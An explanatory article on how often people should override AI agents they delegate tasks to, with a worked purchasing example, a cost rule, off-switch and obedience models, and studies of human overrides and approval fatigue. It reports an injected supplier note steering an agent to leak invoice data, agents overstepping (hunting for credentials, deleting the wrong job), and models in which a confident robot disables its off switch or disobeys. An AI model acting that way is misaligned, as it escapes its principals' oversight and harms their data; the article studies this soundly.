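# How often humans should override AI agents they have delegated tasks to

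## What it means to delegate a task and to override the agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The principal is the person or organisation that delegates the task and on whose behalf the agent acts. Delegation spares the principal the work, but the agent may misread the task, make a serious mistake or follow instructions planted by an outsider, and the principal must then decide whether to step in. How often to do so is a question about human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of automated systems. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in the operation of high-risk systems and to reverse, override or disregard their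 output, but this requirement does not settle how often they should do so.

The mandate is what the principal has told the agent to do and the limits on how it may do it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of content in a mandate. It states the purposes of the delegation and which comes first when they conflict. It defines the agent's authority by specifying which actions, data and counterparties are in scope. It names the considerations, such as a duty of confidentiality, that should guide the agent where the rules don't cover a case. It also lists the triggers that require the agent to pause or contact the principal.

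A manager who delegates to an employee can leave much unwritten, because the employee picks up the firm's habits from colleagues and the manager can ask whether she sees why a point matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither works reliably with an AI agent, since it has no professional upbringing to draw on and talking to it is not guaranteed to change its dispositions. They borrow only in part from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation to someone who knows more than the person delegating. That theory assumes an agent with interests of its own, which the principal aligns through incentives. An AI agent may instead have dispositions that diverge from the mandate, and a bonus will not correct those, so the principal has to rely on limits, reports and the power to overrule the agent.

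A manufacturer might delegate its routine buying to an AI agent that places about 2,000 orders a month. The agent reads stock levels and production plans, decides what to reorder and when, compares quotations, picks a supplier, issues the order, books the delivery and pays the invoice once the goods arrive. Most of this is plausible. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes warehouse systems in which one AI component decides to reorder a good and another can select the supplier and schedule the transport.

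Some of the purchasing agent's possible errors, such as a wrong quantity or a duplicate order, are small and obvious when the delivery arrives. More seriously, the agent might pay a fraudster who has emailed new bank details in a known supplier's name, or bind the firm to a long contract on poor terms. The hardest errors to notice appear only across many orders. Baum and colleagues give the example of a secretary agent that works for the head of a research group. Each refusal of a meeting is reasonable when taken alone, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on the students she is supposed to supervise. The purchasing agent could likewise take the cheapest quotation every time and, after half a year, leave the firm dependent on one supplier.

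### The forms an override takes

An override is any act by which the principal blocks, halts, replaces or undoes an agent's decision. The mildest is to refuse approval, which is the principal's consent to an action before the agent takes it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on agents that operate a computer much like a person, lists two points at which to seek approval: a preview of the whole plan, and a confirmation before a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. Refusal takes one click and comes before any damage. However, it requires the agent to wait, the screen to show what the action will do, and the person to know enough about the matter to judge it. Refusal also leaves the task undone, so a buyer who refuses an agent's order for bolts still has to get bolts for the production line.

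Interruption stops an agent that is already at work. Here the human has to notice that something is wrong, have a control that halts the agent, and settle what happens to the step in progress. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agent systems and treat that last point as an open design problem: the agent might abort at once or finish its current step, and each choice can leave a mess. Nor can the principal take the control itself for granted. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, 20 document a way to pause or stop, and five leave users no easy way to steer the agent until it has finished. (A product may have a stop button that its maker never documented, so 20 is a minimum.)

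A principal who corrects the agent changes a decision and lets the agent carry on. Herrmann ranks such interventions on six levels by the mental effort they take. The lowest level is holding back a single order until a storm has passed. Entering data about an emergency takes more thought, and changing the rule on which goods count as urgent takes still more, because the person has to foresee what the new rule will do. The highest level is holding back one order that other deliveries depend on. Herrmann derived the ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested it on users, but it is plausible that the human must understand more the further a correction reaches beyond the case at hand. He also distinguishes a correction, which applies once, from a lasting change to the system. A buyer who reduces the same order every week should change the agent's mandate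 instead.

In a takeover, the principal halts the agent and does the work or directs it step by step. No other kind of override requires as much of a person at short notice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes ways to test claims about an agent's autonomy, would measure how long the human takes to acknowledge the agent's call and how long he or she takes to gain competent control. It would also check what information is handed over, whether the state of the work is preserved, and what the agent does in the meantime. Gaining control can take much longer than acknowledging the call. For example, a buyer may answer a purchasing agent's call within a minute and then need an hour to find out which of forty open orders the suppliers have already confirmed.

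To undo an agent's decision, the principal needs a log of what happened and often the cooperation of a third party. A supplier may accept a cancellation before dispatch but refuse it the next day, and money sent to a fraudster may never come back. Ending the mandate is the most drastic form of override. The principal withdraws the task and the agent's access, and someone must then honour or cancel the agent's commitments and find another way to get the work done. People put off such a disruptive step, so when milder forms of override are missing, they use the drastic ones too late or leave them in place too long. Herrmann observes that users avoid an emergency stop if restarting is laborious, and instead let a faulty process run or work around it. He also reports that some lorry drivers switch off a brake assistant that reacts wrongly near motorway entrances and then forget to switch it on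 again.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight commonly distinguish between having a human "in the loop" and having one "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where people supply training data.

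Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, modify or override them. The difference matters in practice when the human doesn't respond. If the purchasing agent shows a manager an order while she is at lunch, an order that needs her approval waits, but one that she has an hour to veto goes out. An older, influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements at neighbouring levels, five and six, which makes the difference look small.

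Under this definition, a mandatory signature counts as a gate even when signing has become routine. The definition therefore identifies who causes a decision, but not whether anyone has thought about it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

People on the loop can also act at different times. They may watch live and intervene immediately, review logs later, which can change only the agent's future conduct, or set limits before the agent starts, which Baum and Laux call the anticipatory mode. One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (a gate), may overrule the choice of route (a switch), and can influence emergency braking only by setting its sensitivity in advance.

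### Three things that "how often" can mean

The question of how often a human should override an agent conflates how often the human checks the agent's work, how often the agent asks for approval, and how often the human overrules it. A purchasing manager might read the agent's order log every morning, receive four approval requests a week, and cancel one order a quarter. Any of these rates can change without the others changing.

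According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action but 39% of the plans it submits. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission requests switched off. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, and it interprets the 3% as a sign of reflexive clicking. But users may also have rejected few requests because most probably concerned harmless commands. A low override rate may mean that the agent is good or that the user is inattentive, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which.

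Experienced users of Claude Code answered fewer approval requests than new users but overruled the agent more often. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study. Part of the change may come from settings, because Claude Code asks users to approve every action until they tell it not to.

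A principal may also hold the power to override and never use it. Section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act lets the elected government overrule the central bank on policy. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, if the Treasurer and the bank's board cannot agree, the board sets out its position in a statement, and the Treasurer may ask the Governor-General to determine the policy on the advice of the Federal Executive Council. The board must then carry out that policy. The government accepts responsibility for it, and the Treasurer lays the order before both Houses of Parliament with statements from the government and the board. According to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, a Treasury official told a Senate committee in 2024 that nobody had ever used the power.

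An independent review had recommended repeal, partly because the power had never been used and partly because comparable countries manage without one. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, defended it before the committee. He said the procedure is so politically demanding that governments would use it only in rare and extreme circumstances, and that without it a government in a crisis would rush through a new law. The economist Steven Hamilton pointed to the 1930s, when the central bank of the day refused to lend to the government and ministers had no recourse. The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* reports that the Greens made keeping the section part of their deal on the reform, and it remains in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (2025). The public record doesn't show whether the power has ever influenced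 the board, but the government has had full authority to overrule throughout and has never used it. This is a reserve power, meaning a power to overrule on delegated matters that is always held but seldom used.

### Continuous control, emergencies only, or decisions reserved beforehand

Under continuous control, the principal approves each action, or watches throughout and stands ready to intervene. An override is least disruptive before the agent acts. Nobody can predict which actions will be bad, and some cannot be undone, so the argument for continuous control is that the principal, who must live with the results, should see each action first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, accepts this argument for irreversible actions, which it says always warrant approval, and it counts purchases among them. For the purchasing agent, that means 2,000 approvals a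 month, or about 95 every working day.

Under emergency-only intervention, the principal leaves the agent alone until an alarm or visible harm requires a stop. Defenders of this approach argue that the only benefit of delegation is the attention it saves. Each intervention uses some of that attention, and may also replace the decision of an agent that has read every quotation with one by a person who has read none. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that following an agent too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

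A third answer is for the principal to choose the points of intervention before the agent starts. Reserved decisions stay outside the mandate, and the principal must take them. Triggers bring the principal in when something unusual happens, and the agent handles the rest alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. Baum and colleagues reach a similar position by ruling out two alternatives. They argue that step-by-step review defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that periodic review of overall patterns comes too late for harms that build up unseen, so the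 principal must do more of the work in advance. They concede that no principal can write down everything that matters, and they expect the mandate to change after each inspection of the agent's actions.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Continuous control is worthwhile only if people who approve hundreds of actions still catch the bad ones. Intervening only in emergencies requires alarms that go off early enough to prevent at least some of the harm. Reserving certain decisions for humans assumes that a firm can identify the decisions that matter before it has seen the agent get one wrong.

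## When an override improves the result

Whether a human check does more good than harm depends on how often the agent errs, how much harm its errors do, how many of them the human catches, and how much time and effort the checking takes. A simple rule combining these quantities gives a first estimate of how often the human should step in.

### A cost rule for reviewing an action

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to place an order. With probability p the order is harmful and will cost the firm L. Otherwise it will bring a benefit B. If nobody reviews the order, the firm's expected gain is (1 − p)·B − p·L.

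Now add a reviewer who can approve the order or block it. The reviewer catches a share c of the harmful orders, wrongly blocks a share f of the good ones, and costs k per order in working time and delay. A blocked order brings neither gain nor loss, so the firm can expect (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − c)·L − k. Review pays if this amount is larger than the amount without review, which simplifies to:

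p·c·L > (1 − p)·f·B + k

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost to mistaken blocks plus the cost of the review.

In an invented example of the rule, one order in ten is harmful (p = 0.1). A harmful order costs the firm 50 euros and a good one brings in 10 euros. The reviewer catches only a fifth of the harmful orders (c = 0.2), blocks 3% of the good ones (f = 0.03) and costs 0.50 euros per order. On average, reviewing an order prevents a loss of 1.00 euro, gives up 0.27 euros in benefits and costs 0.50 euros, for a gain of 0.23 euros. The firm gains 460 euros a month on 2,000 orders.

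The firm can gain more by reviewing only the risky orders, if it can identify them. Suppose half of the 200 riskiest orders are harmful. Reviewing only those 200 gains 4.35 per order reviewed, or 0.435 averaged over all 2,000 orders. That is nearly twice the gain from reviewing everything, because reviewing the other orders loses money.

| Orders reviewed | Share harmful | Loss prevented | Benefit lost | Cost of review | Gain per reviewed order | Gain averaged over all orders |
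|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Riskiest tenth | 50% | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 4.35 | 0.435 |
| Other nine tenths | 5.6% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.23 | −0.205 |

Solving the rule for p gives the risk at which review breaks even, (f·B + k)/(c·L + f·B), which is 7.8% here. This threshold falls steeply as the cost of a mistake rises. If a mistake would cost 5,000 euros, as a payment to a fraudster might, review is worthwhile once about one order in 1,250 is harmful. If it would cost 5 euros, review is worthwhile only when more than 60% of orders are harmful. So a firm should set a separate review rate for each kind of action. A single rate for the whole agent, such as checking every tenth order, makes sense only if the firm can't tell risky orders from safe ones.

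The gain from selective review therefore depends on how well the firm ranks orders by risk. If it picked the tenth of orders to review at random, the gain would shrink to 0.023 per order. With these numbers, selective review beats reviewing everything only if at least 30% of the selected orders are harmful. An agent's own estimate of its risk may not identify harmful orders that well, particularly when an outsider has deceived the agent.

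Review can also be profitable when most overrides are mistakes. In the example, the reviewer blocks 20 harmful orders and 27 good ones out of 1,000. More than half of the blocks are wrong, but the firm still makes money from them because a harmful order costs five times what a good one brings in.

The rule assumes a fixed catch rate, but someone who reviews 200 orders a month may check each one more carefully than someone who reviews 2,000. If the catch rate on the riskiest tenth rose to one half, the gain would be 1.185 per order instead of 0.435. The rule also assigns a blocked order a value of zero, even though the production line may still need the bolts. It leaves out the value of what the principal learns from a review, such as that the agent misreads one supplier's quotations. It relies on averages, which are wrong for a loss that would bankrupt the firm. It is also applied to each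 order separately, so it doesn't account for a growing dependence on one supplier or for errors that make later errors more likely.

### Deferring to a human who may be wrong

Unlike the cost rule, which takes the principal's point of view, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the agent's. It examines whether a robot that aims only to benefit a human, but is unsure what would benefit her, should let her switch it off.

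The robot in their game has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. The action is worth U to the human, who knows its value. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. Acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value, and switching off is worth zero, so the best the robot can do without asking is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring is the difference:

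E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The expected gain from letting a rational human decide can't be negative, since the human does at least as well in every case as the robot would have done by itself. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. In effect, the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action's utility, U, is positive.

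In the invented purchasing example, an order is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. The expected value is 4 if the agent acts at once and 9 if it defers to a rational principal, so deferring adds 5. The cost rule gives the same 5 for a reviewer who catches every harmful order, never blocks a good one and costs nothing. With the fallible reviewer, the expected value rises only from 4 to 4.73. Human error reduces the gain to 0.73, and the cost of review reduces it further to 0.23. Most of the loss comes from harmful orders that the reviewer lets through.

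Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error in a different way. Their "noisily rational" human is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring is worth:

σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how much that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. An override therefore helps most when the agent is unsure and the human judges actions well. In the paper's counterexample, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what to do and the toddler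 can't judge how well it is doing it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The assumption that people err mainly when little is at stake favors the human reviewer. Fraudsters make requests for new bank details look routine, so a reviewer may miss the order that costs the most.

The cost rule compares review only with letting the agent act, and leaves out the option of not acting, which the robot had because it could switch itself off. In the riskiest tenth of orders, half are harmful and an order is worth −20 on average. Forbidding them all would gain 20 per order, or 2.0 averaged over all orders, against 0.435 for review. Review would beat the ban only if the reviewer caught at least 83% of the harmful orders. In general, an agent shouldn't act unreviewed once p exceeds B/(B + L), which is one in six here. This favors reserving such decisions for the principal, although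 a human then has to do the work and may also make mistakes.

A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing by waiting for her, and defers only if she never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the danger that a robot that is too certain, and knows the human to be irrational, has less incentive to let her switch it off. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose a useful action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

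The model covers a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. The result also applies only to an agent that aims at the principal's benefit. An agent whose dispositions diverge from its mandate may have no reason to wait, so the principal needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

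### Agents that misjudge what the principal wants

An agent that always obeys people will repeat any mistakes they make. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out what the agent could gain by disobeying. In their model, a human repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot chooses whether to comply. Both benefit from the same outcomes, but only the human knows what she values. The robot infers her values from the orders she has given and picks the action that best serves those values.

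"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders never does worse, in expectation, than one that always obeys, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. Over time, the robot learns what she values and follows an order only when it is the best choice available. The more erratic her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because erratic orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

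These results assume that the robot has the right list of things the human might care about. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose lists were too long or too short. Robots whose lists included irrelevant things obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose lists left out relevant things obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

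The purchasing agent could easily make this mistake. Suppose it considers only price, quality and delivery time, and a manager keeps ordering from a more expensive supplier so that the firm doesn't depend on a single source. Because the agent doesn't account for dependence, it can explain these orders only as errors, and it would become more confident that the manager is careless. Her orders are actually evidence that the agent's model is incomplete, so the overrides that look irrational to it may be the ones it most needs to follow.

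The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and records how often its own model would have led it to do what the human asked after a single order. A robot that uses one common method to estimate the human's values will almost always follow a first order if its list of features is complete. If the recorded rate is well below 100%, the list is probably too short and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with ten initial orders, this test improved the results of robots that lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others.

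Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. This supports close involvement by the principal early in a delegation, when the agent learns most from each correction. But the experiments used simulated humans with fixed values and random errors. A real manager may change her mind or misunderstand the order in front of her, and the paper doesn't test how well a robot would learn from her.

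### When one error makes the next more likely

An agent that misreads a stock level may order the wrong quantity, then record the order as proof that the stock was low. Because its later actions rely on such records, one error makes others more likely, which raises p in the cost rule. If p is normally 5%, it is below the break-even point of 7.8%, and review isn't worthwhile. If an error doubles p to 10%, review is worthwhile until p falls back below 7.8%.

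*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this situation with a Hawkes process, a statistical description of events that temporarily raise the rate of further events, as earthquakes do with aftershocks. The events here are incorrect claims about the project and invalid actions, and either kind can raise the rate of both. A supervisor switches between leaving the agent alone and directing the work with the agent's help. While directing, the supervisor also decides how much effort to spend on checking.

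In the model, human control costs more than AI control, each handover in either direction carries a fee, and checking makes errors less likely to spread. The supervisor sets how urgently to switch, but the timing is partly random. In an illustrative run of the trained policy, the urgency of a takeover rose after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, checking declined and the urgency of handing back rose as the memory of past incidents faded. Because the handover fee discourages frequent switching, it makes sense to wait to return control until the risk is clearly below the level that prompted the takeover.

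The evidence that real agents' errors cluster comes from two sets of logs. The first, AgentLogs, contains sessions of coding agents on GitHub. In one session, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong path after about five minutes, and three minutes later it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. Yan and colleagues kept 163 sessions from five software projects, which contained 50 action errors and 111 false claims. They fitted their model to 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors.

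On those test sessions, the model with a memory of past errors predicted the timing and type of errors better than a model without one. Memory raised the log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the events that occurred, by 15.3 (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2). Averaged over the 52 errors, this makes the observed record about a third more likely per error. The second set, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs of agents on multi-step tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Of the 9,017 decisions in these runs, 270 were failures, and memory raised the log-likelihood by 4.2 per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0).

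This evidence is suggestive but limited. Only eight of the 78 test sessions in AgentLogs had more than one error. An earlier test on 26 sessions gave a smaller gain, and its 95% interval included zero. The researchers moved to the larger test set after exploring the data, and they call the analysis exploratory and the error labels provisional. In one of the five projects, memory made the predictions slightly worse.

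Errors might also cluster because some tasks are hard, without one error causing the next. Either way, a recent error is a reason to look more closely. But the cause affects when to hand control back, because correcting a false claim may end the trouble if the claim caused it, while a hard task stays hard. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong steps inserted into a language model's record lowered its accuracy on later steps, which suggests that one error can cause another. The effect was absent in the tested versions that reasoned before answering, so it may be weaker in newer agents.

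Their results on switching come entirely from simulation. The score combines the quality of the project with penalties for operation, supervision, instability and handovers, and higher is better. When the agent began in control, the trained policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the agent alone throughout. When the human began in control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for permanent human control. Without detailed memory of when errors occurred, the policy scored −97.2 from a human start, worse than never handing over.

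The best amount of human control depended heavily on the model's assumptions. In the standard case, when the agent began in control, the human directed 46% of the simulated time. That share fell to 1% when errors triggered half as many further errors, and rose to 74% when they triggered one and a half times as many. Raising the cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard level reduced the human's share from 76% to 14%. A firm that doesn't know how strongly its agent's errors spread can't use this model to decide how often to take over.

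The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly, but reviewers of the logs found errors afterwards, sometimes with evidence that became available only later in the session. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that late detection lets errors accumulate and may make sustained supervision more valuable. The purchasing agent's supervisor might not discover a wrong quantity until the lorry arrives. By then the agent may have placed hundreds more orders, and a policy of taking over after an error would start too late. The model also does not cover emergencies, because it sets only the probability of a switch within a given time. The researchers leave critical incidents to a separate, immediate override.

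### How people have fared when they overruled algorithms

None of these models shows how well people choose what to override. Field studies of older prediction tools offer some evidence, most of which suggests that people choose poorly.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers measured success by how long workers stayed, because turnover was expensive when the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

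The study then compared managers by how often they made exceptions, hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires, which suggests that they didn't depart from the test only when they knew something useful. Among 445 managers, an increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate was associated with hires staying in the job for 6 to 7% less time. At locations where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, more than half of the benefit of testing disappeared.

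Managers weren't assigned at random to make exceptions. The data also didn't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because better-rated applicants turned down offers. Hoffman and colleagues checked for this by looking at pools with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, and the pattern held. They also found that green applicants whom a manager first passed over and later hired stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them. In the six firms that recorded output, exceptions did not bring in more productive workers. The researchers caution that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

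Chance largely determines which judge hears a bail case, which makes it easier to separate a judge's skill from the difficulty of her cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The study covers a version of the city's risk tool, used from 2016 to early 2020, that scored defendants on factors such as age and criminal record and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including 12% of those for release and 54% of those for detention.

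Detained defendants have no chance to miss a court date or commit a new offence, so nobody can observe whether detaining them was necessary. The researchers used the differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't count as less accurate just for being stricter. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

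The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as the others, and in similar cases, so override rates can't be used to tell who overrides well. The better judges differed in their use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Even with this many cases, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones. A firm with three purchasing managers and a few dozen overrides a year is very unlikely to identify its best managers from outcomes alone.

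More pressure on the human doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their old habits. The tool's advice also influences the person checking it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient advice increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Similarly, a manager who blocks an order that the agent recommended may have to justify herself if production stops, whereas approving it is safe for her.

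Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of experiments found that humans and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content.

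These findings don't transfer directly to AI agents. The hiring test and the bail tool each produced a score from a fixed set of facts, and their errors were wrong predictions. A purchasing agent can also obey a forged email or order 10,000 bolts instead of 1,000, and a person who knows the supplier or the factory may easily spot such errors. The field studies also measured accuracy, whereas the cost rule gives extra weight to expensive mistakes, so a reviewer who is less accurate than the agent can still be worth having. But a reviewer who blocks orders at random stops the same share of good orders as harmful ones. With the invented numbers, blocking a random fifth of all orders would lose the firm 1.30 per order.

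Some of the closest evidence on language models comes from studies of correction. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which outside feedback, including people's written comments, helped models repair faulty code. The gains depended on the quality of the feedback. In a separate study, models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside help did not become more accurate. As with the better bail judges, people helped by supplying information that the machine lacked. A manager who knows that a supplier is about to close has good reason to override the purchasing agent, but merely disliking the look of an order is probably not a good reason.

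## Approving every action

The case for approving every action is that the person who delegated the task is responsible for the outcome, some harm is irreversible, and nobody can list every possible harm in advance. It also assumes that the person approving judges each request. If they don't, the other reasons support only having some check on the agent, and a human clicking "approve" may be a weak one.

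### Harm that nobody can undo or foresee

Some actions, such as a payment to a fraudster, are irreversible, but they may be a small part of what agents do. Cosmic, a software company, reports that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study of agent use in early 2026. About half of the activity in that study was software engineering, where developers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so the share for a purchasing agent is probably higher. Even so, irreversibility is a reason for humans to approve payments and signed contracts, but hardly every check of a stock level.

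The claim that nobody can foresee every harm is well supported. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, although that job might have belonged to a colleague. In another, an agent that couldn't log in to a system began searching settings files for other credentials. A manager listing forbidden actions probably wouldn't have thought of either.

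Approving actions one at a time solves this problem only if the human recognises an unforeseen harm on sight. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, show how a harmful action can look harmless. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who remembers the original restriction and knows how the agent made the file can see what is wrong.

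People also disagree about which actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand, and their agreement on which were risky was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a firm approves an action may therefore depend on who reviews it.

### Whether people judge what they approve

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention when they have to approve many actions. Anthropic published the largest experiment on it in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run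 even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

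The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue but doesn't prove it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failure, because more than four in five testers approved the command even when it appeared early.

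The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A developer with her own project at stake might read more carefully. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that it can run with fewer interruptions. Simon Willison, a programmer who comments on AI security, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the classifier still lets 11% of the commands through.

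Independent experiments with other designs found better human review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They were most lenient when little was at stake. For example, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 who saw an ordinary approval prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe requests.

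| Experiment | People approving every action | Requests per person | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share of these blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | Varied, more than 50 in some sessions | One per session | 13.6% |
| Ting Yan | 34 | 18 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 12 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The tasks differed too much to compare directly, but people did far better where they saw few requests and many of those were bad. Someone who finds two in five requests wrong has much more reason to read the next one than a buyer whose agent has placed 300 sensible orders in a row. The two smaller experiments therefore probably overstate how well people would review a good agent, and review may get worse as the agent improves.

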